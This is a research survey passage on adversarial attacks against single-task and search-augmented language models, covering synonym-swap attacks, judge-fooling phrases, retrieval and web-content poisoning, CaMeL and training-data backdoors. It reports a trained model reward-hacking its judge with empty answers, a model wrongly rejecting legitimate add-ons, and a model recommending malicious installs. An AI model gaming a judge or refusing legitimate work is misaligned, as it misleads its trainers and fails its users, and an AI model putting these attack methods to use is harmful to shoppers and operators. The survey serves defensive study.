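The term comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

In one study, researchers found changes that made every network they tested answer wrongly, usually changes too small for a person to notice. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified various things as "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large left none. Changes designed for one network also fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair,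 even when the networks had learned from different images.

That last result matters for Jatmo because an attacker who can't experiment on a shop's model might instead test attacks on the teacher model it was trained to imitate. How well this would work is untested.

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists three difficulties with attacking text: the input is discrete, so a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can; an edit has to keep the meaning; and the outcome is sensitive to how the model divides text into tokens. An early method, HotFlip, chose which characters or words to replace by using the model's gradients, which measure how its output would respond to a change.

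TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn to find the ones the classifier relies on most. It then tries synonyms that have the same part of speech and keep the whole text similar to the original. Its main target was BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned for one task at a time. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length. This took about 1,100 queries to the classifier per review.

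Many real systems return only a label, with no confidence score. When a toxicity filter blocks an abusive comment, for example, the commenter learns only that it was blocked. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this situation. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then looks for a version closer to the original that still gets the wrong label, keeping track of which word positions seem to matter. With small query budgets, it outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, from BERT to GPT-4o.

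Language models can also write the edits. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that the resulting adversarial texts look natural and often cause errors in models that weren't used to make them. Rewording can also cause errors other than wrong labels. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), it made models misread retrieved passages or draw invalid conclusions from them, which would be a serious fault in a summariser.

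### When has the meaning stayed the same?

TextFooler's headline figure is probably too high. The formal statement requires the right answer to stay the same, but a program can't check that. Jin and colleagues used a substitute, a similarity score that had to stay above a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of a similar attack averaged 2.70. In one case TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling", so a classifier that changed its verdict to negative was arguably right. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker also found more errors than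 in the original.

Jin and colleagues had also asked human judges, and got better results. But they asked whether the two texts were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar because most of their words are the same, even if the meaning is different.

When Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The remaining successes are harder to attribute to changes in meaning or grammar. In one, making a single noun plural changed BERT's classification of a hostile review from negative to positive. The stricter thresholds may have excluded some harmless edits, so the true success rate for valid edits could be higher than measured.

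*Elephant in the Room* (2020) found the same weakness in all the attacks it compared. They changed the original sentiment to some degree, in effect turning favourable reviews into unfavourable ones, which inflated their success rates. TextFooler performed best on most criteria.

Even careful people don't fully agree about meaning. In the hallucination study, two annotators checked a language model's verdicts on 150 examples. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.80 and 0.86 on whether an answer was a hallucination, but only 0.68 and 0.64 on whether two texts meant the same thing.

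Preserving the input's meaning isn't always enough for a valid attack, or always necessary. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether a passage is in modern or early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the right answer. A spammer doesn't need an exact paraphrase, only an email that still sells the product and is still plainly spam.

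### Does a larger model make fewer of these mistakes?

Piet and colleagues tested Jatmo's sentiment and toxicity classifiers only against injections, although people who write reviews and comments have an obvious motive to get them misclassified. The closest available evidence is in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), for which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned base models as classifiers, each for a single task. Like Jatmo's models, these had no instruction tuning, but they learned from 20,000 examples instead of 400 and produced a label directly instead of generating it as text.

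Howe and colleagues tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion on six tasks, including spam detection and IMDB sentiment. They added a short string to the end of each text, leaving the original unchanged. One attack added ten random tokens, redrawing them until it succeeded or reached a set limit. Another, GCG, used the model's gradients to choose the ten tokens. A third, BEAST, built up a string of 25 tokens that looked more like ordinary language. The added strings were mostly nonsense, so they were less likely than synonym swaps to change the right answer. The researchers confirmed this on samples of the data.

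Larger models resisted attack better on only some tasks. On IMDB, GCG made the smallest Pythia model misclassify almost every review and the largest fewer than 20%. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. Larger Qwen models did somewhat better on IMDB but not on spam. Nearly all of these classifiers were accurate on ordinary inputs, so a developer couldn't have predicted the differences from a normal accuracy test.

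Using more computing power for an attack raised its success rate much more reliably than making the model bigger lowered it. In every model family and task, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power. Larger models took more computing power to attack, partly because each query to them uses more.

A model that is hard to break by long search has some protection against attackers who rely on that method, but it may have little against attacks that need less compute. *Risk Under Pressure*, a 2026 jailbreak study, compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It found that the largest was much harder to break than the smaller ones with GCG, a search-based attack, but nearly as vulnerable to attacks that need little compute. It is less clear whether the same holds for misclassification.

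### Adversarial training

The usual reply is to train on the attacks. In its ideal form, adversarial training is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(F_\theta(x'), y\big) \right]$$

$L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The inner part finds the permitted edit of each training example that makes $L$ largest. The outer part adjusts the weights to make the average $L$ on those edited examples as small as possible.

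For the word-weight classifier, the inner problem can be solved easily by replacing each word with the permitted synonym that scores lowest. But in a neural network, the effect of one swap depends on the others. A 50-word review with ten synonyms for each word has $11^{50}$ versions, about $10^{52}$, so training has to rely on a search that may miss the worst one.

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Instead of searching through words, a trainer can push those numbers a short distance in the direction that raises the error most. This is fast, but the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any text an attacker could write.

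Howe and colleagues used real text. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. Then they attacked the updated model. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

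The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on how well the search finds damaging edits to train on. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed data from these experiments to find when GCG's success rate fell to 10% of inputs or lower. Models trained on strings found by GCG reached that threshold, but models trained only on random strings never did, whatever their size. GCG's lowest success rates against the latter were between 15% and 35%, because their training had minimised the error on edits that were far from the worst.

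Training on bad adversarial examples can also harm a model. If an edit has actually turned a positive review into a negative one, training the model to answer "positive" teaches it a mistake. Morris and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered accuracy, while adding examples made under their own stricter rules did not.

### Who gains more from extra computing power?

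Howe and colleagues asked how much an attacker must spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the attacker's cost $A$ grows with the defender's cost $D$ roughly as

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

then $s = 1$ means that the two have to increase their spending at the same pace. For every Pythia model they tested on spam, $s$ was below 1. With $s = 0.5$, for instance, a defender who doubles the training budget forces the attacker to spend only 41% more. For a model of fixed size, therefore, the attack gains more from extra computing power.

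This compares rates of growth, not total costs. The defender trains once, while an attacker using these methods must run a new search for each text. A filter could still put a spammer out of business by making every spam message expensive to disguise.

Increasing model size also helped the defender more than the attacker. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more compute, and attacking the trained models took more compute too. If this trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. Howe and colleagues present this as a projection, since the attacker had the advantage at every size they studied.

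Canale measured the computing power needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% on eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For spam detection, it grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger needed about four times as much computing power for the defence, but its original training had used ten times as much. The defence therefore fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On IMDB the exponent was lower, at 0.35.

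The trend may be less favourable than it looks. Smaller models had more rounds of training, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, and this probably inflated the compute they needed. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same training schedule, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but with a margin of error from −0.37 to 0.87. The analysis measures the compute needed to stop an attack of fixed strength, so it doesn't contradict the finding that attackers gain more when both sides use more compute.

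A defender can also use more computing power to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that process images and text, and found that it helped most when the model had already had adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that extra reasoning works better the more closely the attacked input resembles the training data. This defence can't be used on a classifier that gives its label without reasoning first.

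### Models that grade text

Many developers now use a language model as a judge, to score essays, compare chatbots or check answers during another model's training. The employer's CV scorer is also a judge, and an applicant might get a better score from it without giving it any instructions.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes an experiment in which Raina and others (2024) searched for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it was added to. A phrase of as few as four words, found using a model with 3 billion parameters, also worked on larger models, including GPT-3.5, which then consistently gave top marks regardless of the text's quality. Models that compared two texts were much harder to fool than models that scored one at a time, so the employer might do better to compare CVs in pairs.

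*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found that additions such as emojis and structured formatting also consistently raised judges' scores without changing the content. These edits are harder to fault than nonsense phrases, because some readers do prefer a well-formatted answer. They count as a successful attack only if the judge was meant to score the content alone.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe a failure that they discovered by accident. They were training a model to solve problems, with a second model checking each solution against a reference answer. Training collapsed when the first model stopped solving anything and began to produce only stock opening phrases, which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then gave various judges ten such empty answers, some of them just a punctuation mark or a blank space. An empty answer is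 more than a small edit, but the right verdict is obviously "no". On one mixed set of questions, the judges accepted these shares:

| Judge | Average over ten empty answers | Most successful empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
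| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, fine-tuned to judge | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| The same, with extra empty answers in training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The larger judge did worse in both open families. The last two rows are single-task models, although they started from an instruction-tuned model. Ordinary fine-tuning had removed almost all the errors on these questions, which came from the same project as the training data. But on a second set of questions, the fine-tuned judge accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues reduced this to 0.1% by adding 20,000 solutions to the training data, all cut off after the first sentence and marked as wrong. A 32-billion-parameter version with the same training still accepted one punctuation mark 5% of the time.

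Training against a persistent search is harder than training against empty answers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models, which score answers during RLHF. They edited a worse answer until it outscored a better one, trying 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps. Against a 3-billion-parameter model, simple typing errors and word swaps succeeded 93% of the time. After the model was trained on several kinds of attack together, these edits succeeded 63% of the time, and the average number of steps rose from 98 to 276, counting each failure as 512. Replacing words with plausible alternatives still succeeded 97% of the time, although it took more steps. Training on one kind of edit often gave little protection against another.

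These rates are high partly because the search budget was so large. Tamber and colleagues note that the same models would have looked misleadingly robust with a smaller budget, as SecAlign did under weaker searches. Thorough searches are slow. Nasr and colleagues point out that GCG typically makes 256,000 queries to produce one 20-token string.

### What a certificate covers

Certified defences prove that no permitted edit can change the answer, so their guarantee doesn't depend on how well anyone has searched for attacks. In the word-weight classifier, for example, if the two swaps in the table are the only ones allowed, the lowest score an attacker can reach with one swap is 0.2. That is still positive, so the review is certified against either swap alone, but not against both together.

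A neural network is too complicated for such a direct calculation. One approach, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each layer could produce under all permitted edits, using the range from the layer before. If the final range allows only one label, the answer is certified. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an answer that no permitted edit could change.

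Randomised smoothing takes a vote instead. *S-GBT* (2026), a recent paper on certified robustness to word substitution, cites several methods of this kind, including one that hides words at random. Suppose a review has $n$ words. The defence makes many copies, keeps $k$ randomly chosen words in each and hides the rest. It classifies every copy and returns the most common label. If an attacker replaces $d$ words, a copy can change its vote only if it includes at least one of them. The probability of that is

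$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Replacing $d$ words can therefore change a label's expected share of the vote by at most $\Delta$. If the leading label has a share above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$, replacing any $d$ words can't remove its majority. With 50 words, five of them visible in each copy, and two replaced, $\Delta$ is 0.19, so a label with more than 69% of the vote is safe. With seven replaced, $\Delta$ is 0.55, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the label keeps its majority.

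TextFooler changed about 13 of the 215 words in an average IMDB review. By this calculation, the defence could certify against 13 replacements only if each copy showed ten words or fewer, and ten random words are often not enough to tell whether a reviewer liked a film. More refined calculations give better guarantees, but hiding more words still leaves the classifier with less information. The vote also requires running the model many times for each review, and because the defence can only sample the possible copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

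A certificate that replacing any two words won't change the answer can also be too broad. It covers changing "gripping" to "dull" and "superb" to "dreadful", after which the review is no longer favourable and the answer should change. Restricting the certificate to a list of synonyms avoids this, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the list, and people in Morris and colleagues' study often disagreed with a program's choice of interchangeable words.

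A certificate also doesn't mean that the original answer was right. A toxicity filter can be certified as stable and still wrongly approve an abusive comment. A guarantee about replaced words covers neither added words, such as the strings that Howe and colleagues put at the end of each text, nor a full rewrite of the comment.

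## Can false or slanted content steer a model that ignores instructions?

Suppose the rival seller's invented complaint says that a kettle leaked after a week. It contains no instruction or trick wording, and the model accurately repeats the false claim that a customer had a leak.

Let $R$ be the honest reviews, $r$ the invented one and $y(D)$ a faithful summary of whatever reviews $D$ the model receives. The shop wants $y(R)$, but a perfect single-task model gives it

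$$F(R \cup \{r\}) = y(R \cup \{r\})$$

The model has made no mistake, unlike when a reworded review causes it to assign the wrong label. The application still fails, because shoppers take the summary as a description of the kettle, and part of that description is false.

Separating instructions from data can't help, because the complaint is data and is already treated as data. The model has to use the claims in reviews to summarise them. Even the ideal model in the SecPO paper would repeat the complaint, because it contains no injected instruction. Piet and colleagues note that checking the output for a false verdict is also hard, because the checker needs to be a person or another capable model that reads the same data.

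### Planted documents

Many applications look up information before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a database for the passages most similar to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could choose the model's answers by adding a few false passages to the database. Unlike poisoned training data, these passages don't change the model, and they stop working once someone deletes them.

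In the main test, the attacker could not read the database, query the model or examine the retriever. The retriever had to pick the planted passage out from millions of others, and the model had to give the attacker's answer when it read that passage alone. GPT-4 wrote the false claims, such as a short news item saying that Tim Cook had become head of OpenAI, and the researchers added text that made each passage easier to retrieve.

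They took 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and planted five passages per question. The retriever passed five passages to the model, Google's PaLM 2. The comparison also included the false claims without the retrieval aid, and passages that simply instructed the model what to answer. These are the shares of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer:

| Dataset | Passages in the database | False claims with retrieval aid | False claims alone | Injected instructions |
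|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 69% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 57% | 71% |

Only the results in the last column depend on the model obeying an instruction. False claims worked about as well as instructions without the retrieval aid, and as well or better with it, so a defence that blocked every injected instruction would not have stopped the more effective attack.

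The result is less surprising than the size of the databases suggests. With the retrieval aid, planted passages filled between 89% and 100% of the five places, so the model read almost no genuine passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the method works only when the planted passages retrieved outnumber the retrieved passages with the correct answer, a majority that a rival with one review in ten doesn't have.

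*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an attacker with much less control. Deep-research agents run many web searches and write a report with citations. The attacker can't predict the searches, but on many topics the searches keep returning the same few forum threads, which anyone can add to. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open agents built on GPT-4o-mini. For each topic, they added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to one frequently retrieved page. They made these changes in intercepted search results, not on the real web.

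Success requires two events. The search must return the altered page ($E$), and the report must then mention the invented name ($M$):

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

For the agent called Co-STORM, the search returned the page in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs mentioned the name, which gives 30.7% overall. Across the three agents, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the name when the search had returned the page. These agents normally see only a short extract from each page, and 13 words fill about half of that extract. When the researchers supplied whole discussion threads instead, the added text made up at most 4% of the thread, but 30% to 53% of reports still mentioned the name when the agent had received the text.

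The topic mattered a great deal, as reports often included an invented roadside-assistance company but usually left out an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, one altered page led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports.

### Text written to win a recommendation

A seller may only need the model to prefer one product, not to believe a false claim. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, called this preference manipulation and tested it on commercial systems. When Microsoft's Bing Copilot had to choose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon, it recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time. After the attack, it recommended them 59.4% of the time, slightly more often than the real ones.

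That result came from instructions hidden on the page in tiny white text, so an effective injection defence might have prevented it, though it is often cited as evidence of persuasion. The evidence that content alone can steer a model comes mainly from the team's tests on plugins, which are outside tools that a model selects by reading their descriptions. Wildly exaggerated claims in a description swayed the model's choice without any instruction to choose the plugin, but ordinary praise did not. Nestaas and colleagues therefore warn that a successful defence against prompt injection may not be enough.

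Some later work makes the two hard to separate. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports moving a chosen product to the top of the recommendations 80.3% of the time, on average across four models with search. The added text included optimised strings and invented reasoning and reviews, so the average doesn't show how well an honest-looking review would work.

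Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, separated them better. They gave 13 models the same 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the top entries in ordinary search results with pages promoting the attacker's choice. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended that choice.

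| What the researchers planted | Results replaced | Average success | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search extract above a neutral page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| A page imitating an authoritative institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent sources that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
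| Three sources that cite one another | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The hidden instructions worked in only two of 572 cases, while the sources that cited one another worked in 213. Part of that gap comes from replacing three results instead of one. The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the researchers hid the instructions and the false facts in the same parts of the same pages. On Gemini 3 Flash, the false facts worked eight times as often as the instructions. These results show that models can ignore a fixed set of injected instructions almost completely and still repeat the recommendations on a few fake pages. They don't show that the models are immune to injection, since nobody revised the instructions after they failed.

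Chen, Ren and colleagues explain this by distinguishing instructions from evidence. Training teaches a model to notice and refuse a command in a web page, but a page that looks like a medical institute's contains no command, and the model reaches the recommendation by its own reasoning. Repeating one fake source had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but adding different fake sources that agreed raised the attack's success rate from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three.

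All these experiments guarantee or simulate the attacker's place in the search results, but companies already sell such places. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese marketing firm. They then used the accounts that published the articles to find others that seemed to belong to the same network. They identified 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with 466,357 apparent advertisements written as ordinary articles, often as rankings with the client at the top.

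They then asked nine AI assistants from China and the United States the questions that these articles seemed designed to answer. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages may be independent coverage. Neither figure describes AI search in general, because the researchers picked questions the network had targeted. In a larger set of answers from eight of the assistants, 52% named the network's client and 68% named a leading competitor. The clients might have appeared in some of those answers without the articles, so the study measures how far the articles reach but not how many recommendations they caused.

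Older kinds of search spam may be less of a problem. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a finding that AI search systems filter out traditional spam during retrieval, but that text aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

### CaMeL, and what a fixed plan can't protect

The strictest defences against injection limit what an injected instruction can do without relying on the model to ignore it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, does this with ordinary software. Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to summarise this week's kettle reviews and email the summary to the purchasing manager.

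1. A planning model reads the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but no reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It stores the reviews as a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the reviews and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send an email even if a review tells it to.
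4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin. The summary came from untrusted reviews, so it carries an untrusted tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules that the developer has set. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

The tags follow the data through every step. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts an address from an untrusted email, and the address stays marked as untrusted when the program tries to use it as a recipient.

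*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, while the agent completed a comparable share of its tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as far more secure on AgentDojo than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request. In tests by He and colleagues on a small Qwen model, CaMeL reduced task completion somewhat more.

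The guarantee weakens when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent put text from a database into its request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted and followed an instruction from the database. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. None succeeded once the agents also passed untrusted values to each other through a separate channel.

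None of this ensures that the summary is true. In the shop example, the rival can't change the recipient or add a second email, but the manager still reads the false claim that the kettle leaks. The planning model can't detect the error because it never receives the reviews. The rules can't detect it either, because a tag records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The shop could forbid the agent to send anything derived from untrusted reviews, but that would block every summary.

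Deceptive content can mislead an agent even when the quarantined model may give only very short answers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a defence that restricts this model to certain types of answer, such as yes or no. The restriction stops the model from passing on an injected instruction, but deceptive content can still lead it to answer "yes" wrongly, and an agent that relies on that answer may then choose an attacker's software project.

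Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same gap in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In one example, an assistant emails a user's schedule to the user's boss. If the plan is fixed in advance, a hostile calendar entry can't redirect the email but can rewrite its contents. They say the problem remains when the agent writes a program, as in CaMeL.

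In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a product recommender that summarises customer reviews. They propose giving each review to a separate model, which may only report on fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary code then combines the reports. An injected instruction in one review can't affect how the system processes the others. It can still make its own review count as praise in every category, but they point out that the attacker could achieve this by "simply writing a good review".

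### Is this an attack on the model, or just misinformation?

That remark suggests an objection to treating false content as an attack on the model. People posted fake reviews long before language models existed, and a shopper who reads the invented complaint directly may believe it too. On this view, the shop's problem is dishonest reviewers, and the model is no more at fault than the web page that displays their reviews.

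The objection seems right about the kettle, since a summary that reports that one customer in ten had a leak describes the reviews accurately. Nestaas and colleagues also find it hard to say where manipulation begins, because search engines encourage websites to match the words people search for, and this also makes a model more likely to recommend a page.

How much influence the false review has also matters. Suppose nine honest customers give the kettle five stars and the rival gives it one star. The average falls from 5 to 4.6. A summary that mentions a single complaint gives the rival about as much influence as the average does. If the summary opens by warning shoppers about leaks, the rival has much more influence, and the excess is the model's error.

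The experiments contain errors of this kind. The 13 models in the study by Chen, Ren and colleagues received the same planted pages, yet the attack's overall success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. If the lies alone explained the result, the models should have done about equally badly. An AI judge that saw only the question and the answer also rated the credibility of corrupted answers at 0.39 out of 1 on average, against 0.79 for the others. The corrupted answers often had visible flaws that a more careful model might have noticed.

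A model can also be too suspicious. When Chen, Ren and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every invented add-on. But with no attack present, it also wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4 mini didn't make this mistake on the clean results, but under attack it recommended the invented add-on in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. That command could install malicious software, and the content that led the model to supply it contained no instructions to the model.

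AI search also means that a false article can be written for an assistant rather than for human readers. The accounts that Tang and colleagues studied on Bilibili, one of the three platforms, had a median of nine followers. Hardly anyone would have seen their claims unless an assistant retrieved the articles and repeated the claims in its own answer, which doesn't show how few readers the author has.

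The classification affects who has to act. If false content is only misinformation, the shop, the review platform and the regulator are responsible, and the model's maker can leave it out of security tests. If it is also a weakness in the model, the maker should measure how easily a few sources can sway the model. Chinese regulators have used both descriptions. They treat undisclosed promotion as a breach of advertising law, and a 2026 bulletin from the country's internet regulator listed malicious marketing aimed at AI assistants as a form of "AI data poisoning". Either way, a low rate of successful injections doesn't show how far a developer can trust the model's summaries.

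### Checking sources, limiting their influence and asking people

The shop's best option is to limit whose reviews it summarises. If it used only those from confirmed buyers, the rival would have to buy a kettle for each false review. A search assistant rarely knows that much about a source. It could exclude whole categories of source, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that removing all user-written pages made the reports worse, although it blocked their attack. Simple tools for spotting unusual text did not reliably find the planted sentences.

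Tang and colleagues argue that platforms should look at accounts instead of single articles, since each article in the network reads like an ordinary one. They looked for accounts that promoted several clients, copied titles from one another or wrote about the same client within a day of others. In a sample of 72 hand-labelled accounts, this method found 92.3% of the network's accounts, and 92.3% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the network. A network that knew the rules could presumably vary its titles and timing.

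Warning the model helps somewhat. Chen, Ren and colleagues prompted three models to examine and compare sources and to watch for injections. The attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

A firmer approach limits how much any one source can change the result. The shop could have a model extract the complaints from each review separately, and let ordinary code include a complaint only if at least two reviewers make it. One invented complaint would then never appear, whatever its wording. But the rule also hides real faults. If 5% of kettles leak and every affected buyer says so, the chance that at least one of ten reviews mentions a leak is

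$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The chance that at least two do is about 9%, so the shop would usually leave a genuine defect out of the summary in order to protect shoppers from one liar.

A rival with two accounts still gets past the rule. Any limit of this kind assumes that separate sources are independent, but an attacker can fake independence, as the tests with three fake sources and the network of 1,985 accounts show. Nestaas and colleagues add that combining separate answers by majority vote suits questions with one correct answer, such as who holds an office, but that it is unclear how to apply it when the model has to choose among competing products.

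An employee is unlikely to pick out AI-written fake reviews by reading them, since the full title of *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) describes such reviews as "indistinguishable to humans and machines". The employee could more easily check whether the summary gives each complaint its proper weight, especially if it links every claim to the reviews behind it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss such links but note that readers have to follow and count them, and that people approve things they shouldn't when they are tired. The shop might therefore reserve human checks for claims that would do serious damage if false, and test those against something other than more reviews. For example, an employee could fill a kettle to see whether it leaks, even without knowing whether a customer really wrote the complaint.

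## What can be planted in, or extracted from, a single-task model's training data?

All the attacks so far reach the shop's model after training, through the text it reads. But a single-task model learns its task from examples, which gives an attacker a chance to interfere earlier. To build one with Jatmo, the shop needs past reviews, a teacher model to summarise them and a base model to fine-tune, all of which other people wrote or trained. A developer who prompts a chat model leaves its maker responsible for the training data, while one who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for part of it. The fine-tuned model may also reveal private text from its examples.

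### If the rival wrote some of the training reviews

Piet and colleagues assume that Jatmo's teacher model, which is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, never receives an attacker's text. A shop can't easily guarantee this if it gives the teacher past reviews, since those came through the same form as future ones.

Suppose that one in a hundred past reviews contains a hidden order from the rival, and that the shop groups reviews at random into 400 sets of ten. The share of sets with at least one order is

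$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

or about 38 sets. In Piet and colleagues' tests on product reviews, the best injection worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo between 93% and 100% of the time, depending on its position. At those rates, the teacher would answer at least 35 of the 38 sets with the rival's false verdict, and the shop would store each verdict as a correct summary.

Fine-tuning would then teach the new model to write the verdict whenever it reads the order. The model would only have to learn that one kind of text goes with one kind of answer, which is also how it learns to summarise. It wouldn't have to understand the order as an instruction. Once the model was in use, the rival could post the same wording again. Piet and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unclear how many bad examples it would take. The rival would have to post before the shop collected its data, and anyone who read the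 stored answers would probably notice the same verdict 35 times.

A fake complaint would harm the training less, because the teacher would report it accurately and the new model would learn to do the same. The shop could also avoid strangers' reviews altogether by training on invented ones.

### Backdoors in the base model

The link between the rival's wording and the false verdict would be a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training but shows only when the input contains a particular trigger $t$. The model returns an ordinary summary for $F(D)$ and the attacker's output for $F(D \oplus t)$. Normal tests don't contain $t$, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

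An attacker could also plant a backdoor in the web text that base models learn from. Researchers used to assume that this required controlling a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean hundreds of millions of tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

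Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when the words are hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down.

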